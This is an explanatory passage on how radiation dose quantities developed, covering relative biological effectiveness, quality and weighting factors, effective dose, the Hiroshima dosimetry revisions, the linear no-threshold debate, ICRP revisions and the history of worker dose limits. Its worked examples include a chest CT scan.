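Cell killing was most efficient at 120 keV per micrometer. Above that, each particle deposits more energy in a cell than it needs to kill it. One gray sends about three tracks through a nucleus 8 micrometers across at 100 keV per micrometer, but only half as many at 200. If one track is enough to kill the cell in both cases, the radiation at 200 kills fewer cells per gray. Transformation was already past its peak at 100, so the most harmful particle was different for each effect.

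### From measured RBEs to an agreed factor

Keeping dose records requires a single multiplier for each type of radiation. In 1951 the ICRP supplied a short list of these, which it called "relative biological efficiency": 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and beta rays, 10 for protons and fast neutrons, and 20 for alpha particles. It assumed that the same figures held for skin injuries, anemia, tumors, cataracts, obesity and reduced fertility, among other effects, but not for gene mutations.

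In 1956 the ICRU tried to make the compromise explicit by defining the "RBE dose" as the dose in rads multiplied by "an agreed conventional value of the RBE". It made the wartime rem the unit of RBE dose, but admitted that the rem had "the same inherent looseness as the RBE" and wanted people to use it only for radiation protection. "RBE" still meant both a measured ratio and a number chosen by a committee.

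In 1962 the ICRU reserved RBE for radiobiology and introduced the quality factor for protection. The dose equivalent, still measured in rems, was the absorbed dose multiplied by the quality factor and any other necessary factors, such as one for radioactive material spread unevenly through the body. The ICRU conceded that its definition left some theoretical points open, including the physical dimensions of some of the quantities, but it met the immediate need for an unambiguous scale.

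The quality factor, Q, depends only on LET. No experiment had to be repeated for each new radiation, because a physicist who knew the LET could look up Q. The ICRP has revised the relationship since then. The 1977 version rose to 20 and stayed there. The 1990 version, which is still current, rises to 30 and then falls, to allow for the wasted energy of very dense tracks. If L is the LET in keV per micrometer, then

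below 10: Q = 1

from 10 to 100: Q = 0.32 × L − 2.2

above 100: Q = 300 ÷ √L

As an alpha particle's linear energy transfer increases from about 80 to about 237 keV per micrometer, its quality factor Q rises from about 23 to a peak of 30, then falls to about 19.

Radiation at any point usually has a mixture of LETs, so the calculation divides the absorbed dose among them. Suppose a point in the body receives 1 milligray, of which 0.2 comes at 5 keV per micrometer, 0.5 at 50 and 0.3 at 100. The dose equivalent is

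0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 13.8 + 0.3 × 29.8 = 16 millisieverts

The 1990 curve came largely from a 1986 report by a joint ICRU and ICRP group, which relied mainly on chromosome damage in human white blood cells. In its 2003 review, the ICRP considered tumors and life shortening in animals more appropriate evidence. The joint group's curve would have given gamma rays a quality factor of about 0.5 and ordinary X-rays about 1. The ICRP chose 1 for both, which is simpler, although the cell experiments suggest a real difference.

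### Weighting factors for whole organs

In 1990 the ICRP stopped using Q to set limits. It thought that the formula had led people to infer "a spurious precision" from biological data that were far too uncertain to support it. The new quantity, equivalent dose, starts from the average absorbed dose in an organ and multiplies it by a radiation weighting factor:

equivalent dose = sum of (weighting factor × average absorbed dose) for each radiation

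The radiation weighting factor depends on the type and energy of the radiation that strikes the body, or that radioactive material inside the body emits, rather than on the LET at each point. The ICRP kept the quality factor, Q, for the quantities that instruments measure, so dose equivalent and equivalent dose are both in use.

The ICRP said it had based the 1990 factors on a review of the biology, but did not list the RBEs it used or explain how it reduced them to single values. It revised some of the factors in 2007. The table compares them with the 1951 list.

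| Radiation | 1951 | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, gamma rays and electrons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protons | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Very slow (thermal) neutrons | no fixed value | 5 | 2.5 |
| Neutrons of 1 MeV | 10 | 20 | 20.7 |
| Neutrons of 10 MeV | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Alpha particles | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The change for protons affected airline crews, who are exposed to particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. With a factor of 5, their annual doses could be high enough for them to count as radiation workers under the ICRP's 1990 recommendations. But fast protons have a low LET for most of their path, and experiments on mice and monkeys with protons of 32 MeV and above mostly found RBEs close to 1. The American NCRP proposed a factor of 2 in 1993, in what the ICRP called a very rare disagreement between them. The ICRP adopted the same value in 2007, choosing 2 instead of 1 because fast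 protons sometimes break up nuclei in the body and release slower, more densely ionizing particles.

For neutrons, the 1990 factors changed in steps, doubling from 10 to 20 as the energy passed 0.1 MeV. The 2007 recommendations replace the steps with a smooth curve. If E is the neutron energy in MeV, the factor is

below 1 MeV: 2.5 + 18.2 × e^(−(ln E)²/6)

from 1 to 50 MeV: 5 + 17 × e^(−(ln 2E)²/6)

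above 50 MeV: 2.5 + 3.25 × e^(−(ln 0.04E)²/6)

The curve rises from 2.5 for the slowest neutrons to 10 at 0.1 MeV, peaks at about 21 near 1 MeV, and falls to about 5 at 100 MeV. The ICRP derived it empirically and warned that its smooth shape does not mean the underlying data are more precise. The ICRP chose a curve because most real exposures involve neutrons of many energies.

The neutron weighting factor peaks at a higher energy than neutron damage does in the laboratory. In cells and small animals, neutrons of about 0.4 MeV do the most damage. On average they give half their energy to a proton, which stops within about 3 micrometers and leaves all its energy at high LET inside one nucleus. A human body is large enough to slow such neutrons until hydrogen atoms capture them, and each capture releases a gamma ray. According to the ICRP, these gamma rays supply 61 percent of the average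 dose to a person from neutrons of 0.1 MeV, compared with 4 percent in a rat and almost nothing in a mouse. At 1 MeV they supply only 15 percent of the dose to a person.

That dilution explains most of the curve's fall at low energies. If the gamma rays have a factor of 1, a total factor of 10 at 0.1 MeV means that the protons and other heavy particles have a factor of about 24. The same calculation gives about 24 at 1 MeV. The ICRP chose the 1990 factors to match Q at a depth of 1 centimeter in a model of the body. Many organs are deeper, so the factors did not allow enough for the gamma rays.

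Suppose a worker's lungs receive 2 milligrays from gamma rays, 0.3 milligray from 1 MeV neutrons and 0.05 milligray from alpha particles emitted by inhaled plutonium.

| Radiation | Average dose to lungs (milligrays) | Weighting factor | Equivalent dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays | 2.00 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Neutrons, 1 MeV | 0.30 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| Alpha particles | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |
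| Total | 2.35 | | 9.2 |

The neutrons supply an eighth of the energy but two-thirds of the equivalent dose. With the 1951 factors, the total would have been 6.0 millisieverts.

The neutron row includes the gamma rays that neutrons produce inside the worker. The calculation multiplies the dose from these gamma rays by 20.7, although identical gamma rays from outside the body have a weighting factor of 1. Even a perfect detector inside the lung could not distinguish a gamma ray produced by neutron capture from an external one, so nobody can measure equivalent dose directly. In its 2003 review, the ICRP regarded this as a flaw and proposed keeping the weighting factors consistent with a factor based on LET.

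The ICRP still uses its 2007 factors, and its Task Group 118 is assigned to review RBE, the quality factor and the weighting factors together. The present factors are for cancer and heritable disease, so how to weight doses for tissue reactions such as burns remains an open problem. The Radiation Safety Institute of Canada's *Radiation Dose Units in Radiological Protection* quotes the ICRP as saying that this needs further consideration.

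### Could Hiroshima supply a neutron RBE?

The weighting factor for neutrons is based on studies of cells and animals. For a time, it seemed that human data could provide it, because the atomic bombs exposed the residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to both neutrons and gamma rays.

In 1965 American scientists produced the first complete system for estimating each survivor's dose, known as T65D. They based it mostly on measurements at the Nevada test site of radiation from bomb tests and from a bare reactor and cobalt-60 sources on a tower. Several tests had used bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, but nobody had tested the Hiroshima design, so they largely had to infer its radiation.

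According to the T65D dose estimates, Hiroshima had received far more neutrons than Nagasaki. Extra cancers among Hiroshima survivors, compared with Nagasaki survivors who had received the same total dose, would then indicate how harmful neutrons were. In 1978 Harald Rossi and Charles Mays used the survivors' leukemias to argue that neutrons were substantially more dangerous than experts had supposed.

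Kaul (1998) recounts in *The Origin of DS86* that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, saw the finding as "an unbearable constraint" on that work. Livermore set out to check the doses, and in 1980 it publicly challenged T65D using Los Alamos's newly published calculation of the radiation that escaped from the two bombs.

Livermore had an obvious interest in the result, but the case did not depend on its work alone. American and Japanese institutions rebuilt the whole system together, calculating how radiation traveled from the bomb through air, houses and bodies. The replacement system, DS86, dates from 1986. Quartz retains a measurable trace of the gamma rays it has absorbed, and measurements on quartz from the two cities agreed better with the new gamma-ray doses than with the old ones. The table shows what changed for a survivor in a house 1,485 meters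 from the point below the Hiroshima explosion.

| Dose (milligrays) | 1965 system | 1986 system |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons, in the open | 120 | 9.3 |
| Gamma rays, in the open | 240 | 517 |
| Neutrons, in bone marrow | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Gamma rays, in bone marrow | 130 | 244 |

The neutron dose fell by a factor of about ten and the gamma-ray dose roughly doubled, which removed most of the evidence about neutrons. Under the 1965 doses, doubling the assumed RBE from 10 to 20 would raise this survivor's weighted marrow dose from 225 to 320 milligrays, or 42 percent. An error that large should be visible in the leukemia rates of thousands of people. Under the 1986 doses, the same change raises the weighted dose from 255 to 266 milligrays, or 4 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the other uncertainties.

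Physicists went on arguing about the neutron doses for years. Neutrons make certain atoms radioactive, and samples of cobalt and europium from Hiroshima suggested that more neutrons had traveled beyond 1,500 meters than DS86 predicted. Kaul thought the Hiroshima neutron doses might need to rise as much as fivefold. But that correction did not fit the sulfur samples, which respond only to fast neutrons. No physically possible bomb could have produced all the measurements, so he suspected an error in the data on how neutrons pass through air and other materials.

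The National Research Council noted that neutrons made up only 1 to 2 percent of the absorbed dose to organs in Hiroshima, and a third of that in Nagasaki, so even a large correction might have a modest effect. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), the Japanese and American body that follows the survivors, was more concerned. Its *Neutron Discrepancies in the Dosimetry System 1986 Have Implications for Radiation Risk* argues that a neutron contribution of a few percent can disproportionately affect risk estimates, because neutrons' RBE is high and rises as the dose falls.

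As RERF describes, a joint American, Japanese and German group began to recalculate everything in 2000 and produced the DS02 system. Neutrons remained a minor part of the dose.

RERF's regular reports count each gray of neutrons as 10 grays of gamma rays. Cordova and Cullings (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Biological Effectiveness of Neutrons across Organs of Varying Depth*, estimated the value that best fits the survivors' cancers. Using colon doses, they got 80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 to 190. That is some evidence that 10 is too low, but it would be hard to choose a weighting factor from a range that wide.

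Estimates of the cancer risk from neutrons therefore combine human data on gamma rays with animal data on RBE. Kellerer and Walsh (2002), in *Solid Cancer Risk Coefficient for Fast Neutrons in Terms of Effective Dose*, start from atomic bomb survivors' excess risk at a gamma-ray dose of 1 gray and assume an RBE of between 20 and 50 at that dose. With an RBE of 20, each milligray of neutrons raises the risk of dying from a solid cancer by 0.8 percent of its normal level, and with an RBE of 50, by 1.6 percent. The estimate only doubles, although the RBE is two and a half times higher, because assuming a higher RBE also means attributing more of the survivors' cancers to their small neutron dose, and so fewer to gamma rays.

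## Does a dose in sieverts measure harm to a person?

An equivalent dose is the dose to a single organ. Suppose radioactive iodine gives one worker's thyroid 100 millisieverts, while gamma rays give every organ of another worker 100 millisieverts. The numbers are the same, but the second worker has a much higher risk of cancer. The ICRP needed a quantity that safety staff could use to compare the two workers' risks and to add up both kinds of dose when one person received them.

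### One number for the whole body

According to Martin (2020), in *Effective dose in medicine*, the solution dates from a 1975 proposal to multiply the dose to each organ by a factor for its sensitivity, then add the results. The ICRP adopted the idea in 1977 and called the total the "effective dose equivalent". *Evolution of dosimetric quantities of International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* explains the factor as the tissue's share of the total stochastic risk when the whole body receives a uniform dose:

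effective dose = sum of (tissue weighting factor × equivalent dose to the tissue)

The tissue weighting factors add up to 1, so 100 millisieverts to every organ gives an effective dose of 100 millisieverts. The thyroid's factor is now 0.04, so 100 millisieverts to the thyroid alone gives an effective dose of 4 millisieverts, which the ICRP treats like 4 millisieverts to the whole body. Using effective dose, employers could compare the risk of radiation work with the risks of other jobs, whichever organs the radiation reached.

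The 1977 list named only six tissues and put the rest in a "remainder". In 1990 the ICRP shortened the name to effective dose and gave more organs their own factors, because the atomic bomb survivors had developed extra cancers in them. It revised the list again in 2007. *Sensitivity of effective dose to changes in tissue weighting factors* (Otto, 2025) compares the 1990 and 2007 versions.

| Tissue | 1977 | 1990 | 2007 |
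|---|---|---|---|
| Gonads | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Breast | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Bone marrow, lungs (each) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Colon, stomach (each) | in remainder | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Thyroid | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Esophagus, liver, bladder (each) | in remainder | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Bone surface | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skin | none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brain | in remainder | in remainder | 0.01 |
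| Salivary glands | none | none | 0.01 |
| Remainder | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

### A chest scan

A chest CT scan shows how the calculation works. The organ doses below are illustrative but realistic for an adult. For X-rays, each milligray counts as one millisievert.

| Tissue | Dose (milligrays) | Tissue factor | Contribution (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 15 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
| Breast | 14 | 0.12 | 1.68 |
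| Stomach | 6 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Remainder | 6 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Bone marrow | 5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Esophagus | 15 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Thyroid | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Liver | 7 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Bone surface | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Colon | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Skin | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gonads, bladder, brain, salivary glands | about 0 | 0.14 in total | 0.00 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 7.0 |

The effective dose is 7 millisieverts, although the lungs receive 15 and the bladder almost nothing. A doctor can compare this with the effective dose from a bone scan, in which a radioactive tracer irradiates quite different organs.

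The same scan comes to 5.9 millisieverts with the 1990 factors. The 2007 revision therefore raised its effective dose by 18 percent without any change to the X-rays or the patient, mostly because it more than doubled the breast's factor.

Effective dose is less sensitive to such changes when the whole body is exposed. Otto doubled each tissue factor in turn, or set it to zero, and rescaled the others so that all the factors still added up to 1. For photons above 50 keV that struck the whole body, effective dose mostly changed by less than 5 percent. At lower energies, where few photons get past the surface, changing the factor for the breast changed it by up to 60 percent.

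### Where the factors come from

The ICRP calls the harm that it divides among the organs "detriment". To calculate the current figures, it started mainly with cancer cases among the atomic bomb survivors and estimated how much a given dose raises the lifetime risk of cancer in each organ, separately for men and women (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021, *The use of dose quantities in radiological protection*).

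The atomic bomb survivors received their doses in seconds, and many doses were high. Small or slow doses usually do less damage per gray, so the ICRP divided most of the cancer risks by 2. Martin describes this factor as an approximation that reflects earlier methods and the views of commission members. Some other assessments divide by 1.5, which makes the estimated risk a third higher.

The ICRP next had to apply the Japanese results to other populations. Suppose that 10 in 100 people in the study population would normally get a certain cancer, and that a dose of radiation raises this to 12. In a population where only 1 in 100 normally gets it, the same dose might also add 2 cases per 100 people, or it might raise the number by the same 20 percent, adding 0.2 of a case. The data rarely show which is right. The ICRP assumed the same number of added cases for breast cancer, the same percentage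 increase for thyroid and skin cancer, and a mixture for most other organs, in proportions based on committee members' expert opinion. It then averaged the results over four Asian populations, two European ones and that of the United States.

Finally, the ICRP adjusted for severity, based on how often each cancer kills, how much illness it causes in survivors, and how many years of life it takes. A dose of one gray to everyone would cause an estimated 1,000 skin cancers per 10,000 people, more than all other cancers combined, but these are rarely fatal and count for only 4 units of detriment. The same dose would cause an estimated 42 bone marrow cancers, which count for 61.5 units.

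The total, including an allowance for heritable disease, is 574 per 10,000 people per gray of gamma rays, which gives the ICRP's nominal detriment of 5.7 percent per sievert. The figure for people of working age is 4.2 percent, which is lower because it excludes children, who are more sensitive. The commonly used 5 percent per sievert for fatal cancer is a rounded version of these figures. At 5.7 percent per sievert, the detriment from the chest scan is 0.04 percent, or about 1 in 2,500.

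The tissue factors are rounded too. The lungs account for 15.7 percent of the detriment, the breast for 13.9 percent and the colon for 8.3 percent, but all three have a factor of 0.12. The gonads have a factor of 0.08, partly to account for heritable disease, though researchers have found no increase in it among nearly 77,000 children of survivors.

### The survivors and the nuclear workers

The survivor cohort, called the Life Span Study, includes 120,321 people, among them a comparison group who were more than 10 kilometers away or outside the cities when the bombs fell (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025, *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*). Researchers have lost track of only 0.07 percent of them. The study began in 1950, so it misses the first five years after the bombings, and cancer registries began in 1958. At the end of 2020, 21 percent of the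 members were still alive, at an average age of 83.

Scientists usually report the results as excess relative risk, the proportion by which a dose raises the normal rate of a disease. For people who were 30 at the time of the bombings and have reached 70, earlier analyses estimated an excess relative risk of solid cancer of 0.47 per gray for new cases and 0.42 per gray for deaths. By the second estimate, a dose of 1 gray raised the death rate from solid cancer in this group by 42 percent.

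The 42 percent increase is relative to a person's existing risk, while the ICRP's 5 percent per sievert is a probability of death added to that risk. A rough calculation connects them. If about a quarter of people die of solid cancer anyway, a 42 percent increase at 1 gray adds about 10 deaths per 100 people. Halving that for low doses gives about 5.

About 80 percent of the atomic bomb survivors in the cohort received less than 100 milligrays, and only 2 percent received 1 gray or more. The few who received high doses therefore strongly influence the risk estimate. Nobody can tell from the survivors alone what the same dose would do if it were spread over a working life.

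The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) addresses that gap. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, whose employers had recorded their doses from badges. The follow-up came to 10.7 million person-years. By the end, 103,553 workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancer. The researchers compared workers with others of the same country, sex, age, birth period, type of job and length of employment, and fitted the formula

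death rate = rate without radiation × (1 + β × dose)

The researchers ignored doses from the last 10 years of each worker's life, because a solid cancer takes time to develop and kill. Their best estimate of β, the proportional increase in the death rate from solid cancer per gray, was 0.52, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. At that value, a worker who had accumulated 50 milligrays would have a death rate from solid cancer about 2.6 percent higher than a similar worker with no dose.

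The estimate did not depend on any single country. It was 0.47 without France, 0.41 without Britain and 0.66 without the United States. The researchers had no direct records of smoking, so they repeated the analysis without deaths from lung cancer and cancer of the lung's lining. The estimate changed only modestly, so smoking and asbestos are unlikely to be the main explanation. The early badges are a bigger weakness because they measured some photons poorly. The estimate roughly doubled among workers hired more recently, whose doses were more accurate.

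Both studies use organ doses in grays instead of effective dose. INWORKS uses absorbed dose to the colon, which the researchers estimated from badge readings. They left neutron doses out of this estimate and used employers' records of them, in rems or sieverts, only to group workers. The survivor study uses absorbed dose to the organ concerned, weighted for neutrons, and uses the colon dose for all solid cancers together.

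*Dosimetric quantities and effective dose in medical imaging* advises against using effective dose in epidemiology. Its tissue factors already contain estimates of cancer risk, many of them from atomic bomb survivors, so using it to estimate that risk would be circular. Each revision of the factors would also change the doses assigned to people who died decades ago. A British study is an exception in using sieverts. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 workers for an average of 32 years and found an excess relative risk of 0.28 per sievert for deaths from cancers other than leukemia, with a 90 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.53. For gamma rays, a sievert and a gray are numerically equal, so the results are broadly comparable with those of INWORKS. The two studies are not independent,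 because INWORKS draws its British workers from the same registry.

### Does risk stay proportional to dose?

Adding up effective doses makes sense only if risk is proportional to dose, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. If risk rose with the square of the dose, a second dose of 10 millisieverts would add three times as much risk as the first, and the total would not show this. LNT also assumes that a small dose carries the same risk whether a person receives it over a year or in an hour.

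Direct evidence is hard to get because the predicted effects are small. On the ICRP's figures, if 10,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, the dose will cause 5 cancer deaths. About 3,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, if cancer caused the same share of deaths among them as among the INWORKS workers, and chance alone typically shifts that number by about 46. For the excess to be twice as large as the chance variation, a study would need about 7 million people with the dose and 7 million without it.

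*A message to Fukushima* argues from data on atomic bomb survivors that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is wrong. By 2003, researchers had attributed 527 of the survivors' 10,929 solid cancer deaths to radiation. The dose-response curve for these cancers turns downward at high doses, and at intermediate doses an upward-bending curve fits better than a straight line. At low doses, the article finds no significant difference in cancer rates between survivors and unexposed people, and even reports lower rates. Leukemia, which is more sensitive to radiation, also follows a curve rather than a line.

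The point about high doses has little bearing on low ones, since heavily exposed people may die before a cancer develops. The lack of a significant difference at low doses is also what the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts in a study of this size. The upward curve is a more serious problem for the model. Kamiya and colleagues report that recent analyses of both cancer cases and deaths show possible upward curvature, which would mean that a straight line through the high doses overstates the risk at low ones. They say the reasons are unclear and may lie in differences among cancers. A straight line fits the data for most types adequately, but the data for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, fit a threshold of 0.63 gray.

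INWORKS, by contrast, gives little support to a threshold near 100 milligrays, though it cannot rule one out at a few milligrays. When Richardson and colleagues looked only at doses up to 100 milligrays, the excess per gray roughly doubled, although the confidence interval widened. Over the full range, a line describes the data reasonably well. Adding a curved term improved the fit only modestly, with P values of 0.11 and 0.08, and the curve bent downward.

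The two groups differ in age, so *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* compares workers from an earlier round of INWORKS with survivors who were 20 to 59 when the bombs fell. The excess per gray was similar in both, and the survivor data no longer curved upward. If years of small doses are about as harmful per gray as a single flash, the ICRP's division by 2 is hard to justify, and its risk per sievert may be too low.

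*Major Conclusions TG91 Workshop* (Rühm, 2025), by the chairman of an ICRP task group, gives separate estimates for small doses and slow ones. Each estimate is a factor by which to divide the risk per gray found at large, fast doses. Cell experiments suggest a factor of about 4 or less in either case. In animals, small doses are about as harmful per gray as large ones, while slow doses call for a factor between 1 and 2. Studies of people suggest 1 to 3 for slow doses, and the dose-response curve for atomic bomb survivors suggests 1 to 2 for small ones. The group concluded that factors much above 3 or below 1 are unlikely. That range includes both the ICRP's factor of 2 and a factor of 1, which means no reduction.

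A threshold dose, below which radiation does no harm, remains possible. ICRP Publication 99 concluded that, unless a threshold is virtually certain, allowing for one has the same effect as dividing the risk by a somewhat larger number. For example, a 20 percent chance that low doses do no harm lowers the expected risk by a fifth, which is the same as dividing by 2.5 instead of 2. A small chance of a threshold would therefore not justify treating the risk as zero.

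Harrison and colleagues call the linear no-threshold (LNT) model a prudent interpretation of the evidence. They cite a 2018 review by the American NCRP, which found no other model more pragmatic or prudent for radiation protection. This is a weaker claim than that LNT is true. Critics mostly object to the cost of acting on it at very low doses. On November 26, 2026, the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry, urged the ICRP and governments to take a simpler approach that is in proportion to the risk. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports the association's complaint of a "double standard" in which regulators control planned doses from human activities, however small, but not the doses people get from food and airline flights. The complaint is about how regulators should treat a small risk, and it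 would have some force even if LNT were exactly right.

### What the sievert leaves out

Effective dose describes a "reference person", an average of a male and a female model of the body, and the risk per sievert is an average over both sexes and all ages. Harrison and colleagues give risks for particular groups in a combined European and American population. The table shows how many people in 100 would develop cancer after a uniform dose of 1 gray. Except for leukemia, the risks are already halved for low doses.

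| Age at exposure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| 20–29 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| 30–39 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 60–69 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

A girl under ten has almost ten times the risk of a man in his sixties from the same dose. The effect of age varies by organ. Thyroid cancer risk is more than ten times higher for young children than for people in their thirties, while lung cancer risk hardly changes until about age 60.

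The patient's risk from the chest scan can be estimated from these figures by multiplying each organ's dose by its risk for the patient's age and sex, then adding the results. For a woman in her twenties, the total is about 0.085 percent, or 1 in 1,200, with breast cancer the largest part. For a man in his sixties, it is 0.015 percent, or 1 in 6,700. Both patients have an effective dose of 7 millisieverts if their organ doses are the same. The risk is lower still for someone who is already seriously ill, because a cancer from the scan would take years to appear.

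The ICRP chose one set of factors for everybody because it wanted a single set of limits that protected all workers equally, without separate rules for women or the young. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the ICRP could instead calculate effective dose separately by age and sex, which would answer the criticism that the present system does not adequately protect women and children.

Effective dose is also less precise than it looks. Martin puts its uncertainty in medical imaging at about 40 percent either way, even as a measure of relative risk to the reference person. The actual risk to that person could be higher or lower than the estimate by a factor of three, and further off if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is wrong. He advises quoting effective doses below 1 millisievert to only one significant figure.

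Effective dose can also fail to reflect an obvious injury. Suppose a narrow X-ray beam gives 5 grays to 1 percent of a patient's skin, enough to redden it. The average dose over all the skin is 50 milligrays. Multiplying this by the skin's factor of 0.01 adds only 0.5 millisievert to the effective dose, about as much as an X-ray image of the spine might give.

A dose in sieverts may include radiation that the person has not yet received. For radioactive material inside the body, the ICRP counts the whole dose that an adult will receive over the next 50 years and assigns it to the year of intake. With plutonium-239, a person usually receives less than 10 percent of this committed dose in the first year. A worker whose record shows 20 millisieverts from inhaled plutonium may have received less than 2 millisieverts by the end of that year.

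The sievert also confuses people, which the Radiation Safety Institute of Canada says is no surprise. A reader who sees "100 mSv" cannot tell whether it refers to an organ or the whole body. For a dose to the thyroid alone, the two figures differ by a factor of 25. Limits that protect the skin and eyes from tissue reactions are in sieverts, while the thresholds for those reactions are in grays.

### Publication 147

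Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) concluded in ICRP Publication 147, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, that effective dose may serve as "an approximate indicator of possible risk". The wording is cautious because most of the doses in question are below the level at which anyone has observed extra cancers.

The main use of effective dose is to plan protection for workers and the public and to check that doses stay within limits. In medicine, it can help doctors compare different kinds of scan and decide whether a scan is worthwhile. For comparing the same kind of scan between two hospitals, the publication recommends quantities that the machines can measure. If nearly all the dose goes to one organ, as in mammography, doctors should use the absorbed dose to that organ. A best estimate of one person's risk requires organ doses, the biological effectiveness of the radiation,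 and risk figures for that person's age, sex and population, as in the chest scan above.

Effective dose is mainly for doses below 100 millisieverts, but the publication accepts its use up to about 1 sievert in emergencies, as long as someone also checks for tissue reactions. When a person receives such a dose quickly, the risk per sievert is about twice the nominal figure, because the division by 2 no longer applies.

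The publication also warns against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict deaths. If 100 million people each received 0.01 millisievert, multiplying by the nominal risk would give 50 deaths. The ICRP considers such predictions more misleading than informative because the uncertainty at that dose is so large.

The biggest proposed change is to stop using equivalent dose as a separate quantity for protection, which the ICRP concluded is unnecessary. Equivalent dose would remain a step in calculating effective dose, but the limits for the skin, hands, feet and lens of the eye would be in absorbed dose, in grays. Those limits exist to prevent tissue reactions, but the radiation weighting factors in equivalent dose are for cancer and heritable disease, so equivalent dose in sieverts tends to overstate the danger of densely ionizing radiation to the skin.

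Using grays for tissue reactions and sieverts for cancer would make the units easier to interpret. Cataracts and diseases of the heart and blood vessels do not fit neatly into either category, because they may have thresholds as low as 0.5 gray, or possibly none.

### The revision in 2026

The change will take effect only when the ICRP replaces its 2007 recommendations, which it plans to do around 2030. It has appointed a Strategic Planning Group, led by Simon Bouffler of Imperial College London, to coordinate the drafting. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* describes three stages of work: choosing topics, reviewing them in task groups, and combining the results. The first stage is essentially complete, and the second is under way. One of the commission's main aims is to simplify the system.

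In April 2026, ICRP (2026) reported that the review of low doses and dose rates was final and due for publication that year. Task groups expected to have drafts ready for expert review in 2027 on cancer risk and detriment, radiation weighting, heritable effects, and circulatory disease. If the commission adds circulatory disease to detriment, the sievert will cover a harm it now leaves out. Other groups are reconsidering how to classify radiation's effects and whether protection should vary with characteristics such as age and sex. In May, ICRP (2026) planned to open a draft of new dose figures for CT scans to public comment in June.

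The tissue weighting factors may therefore change again, which would change the effective dose calculated for every chest scan. The ICRP's limits for the skin, hands, feet and eyes remain in equivalent dose until the new recommendations appear.

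## Which quantities do limits and instruments use now?

The ICRP recommends limiting a worker's effective dose to 100 millisieverts over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. Its forerunner's first limit, in 1934, was 0.2 roentgen a day. Comparing the two requires several assumptions, because the quantity used to set limits changed more than once between them.

### The worker limit since 1931

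*線量* (Tada, 2012), a Japanese history of radiation dose, lists each limit with its quantity. The table's last column puts the main limits on one rough scale. The "US committee" later became the NCRP.

| Year and body | Limit for workers | Quantity | Rough equivalent (millisieverts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, US committee | 0.2 roentgen a day | Exposure in air | 600 |
| 1934, ICRP's forerunner | 0.2 roentgen a day | Exposure at the skin | 440 |
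| 1936, US committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | Exposure in air | 300 |
| 1949, US committee | 0.3 roentgen a week | Exposure | 150 |
| 1954, ICRP | 0.3 rem a week | RBE dose to marrow, gonads and eye lens | 150 |
| 1956, ICRP | 0.1 rem a week | RBE dose to whole body or gonads | 50 |
| 1958, ICRP | 5 rem for each year of age over 18 | RBE dose to marrow, gonads and eye lens | 50 |
| 1977, ICRP | 50 millisieverts a year | Effective dose equivalent | 50 |
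| 1990 and 2007, ICRP | 100 millisieverts in 5 years | Effective dose | 20 |

The scale assumes 50 working weeks a year and, for the daily limits, six working days a week. *Maximum Permissible Dose*, a US Army medical text, describes the 1949 change as roughly halving the limit, to about 15 roentgens a year, which fits a six-day week. With a five-day week, the yearly totals for the three daily limits would be a sixth lower.

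The scale also converts one roentgen to 10 millisieverts, although the figure for muscle is nearer 9.5. The conversion treats the dose to muscle near the surface as the dose to the whole body, which is reasonable for gamma rays. But many of the X-rays in a 1930s hospital were too soft to reach the deeper organs, so the early figures probably overstate the effective dose that the limits allowed.

The 1934 figure is lower than the 1931 one because a reading at the skin includes backscatter. Dividing the 1931 figure by 1.36, the factor in the ICRU's 1956 example, gives 440. Both committees set the limit at 0.2 but differed on where to put the chamber, and that difference alone made the international limit about a quarter stricter.

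### Which cuts followed evidence of harm?

On this scale the limit fell by a factor of 30 between 1931 and 1990 through four cuts, by factors of 2 in 1936, 2 in 1949, 3 in 1956 and 2.5 in 1990. When a committee changed only the quantity, as in 1954 and 1977, it kept the limit's numerical value.

The reasons for the cuts varied. The American committee made the 1936 cut to protect the tissues that make blood, whereas the 0.2 limits had been meant to protect the skin. The Manhattan Project kept the 1936 limit throughout the war, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, and its animal experiments largely supported that limit. The 1949 cut therefore looks like a precaution rather than a response to injuries.

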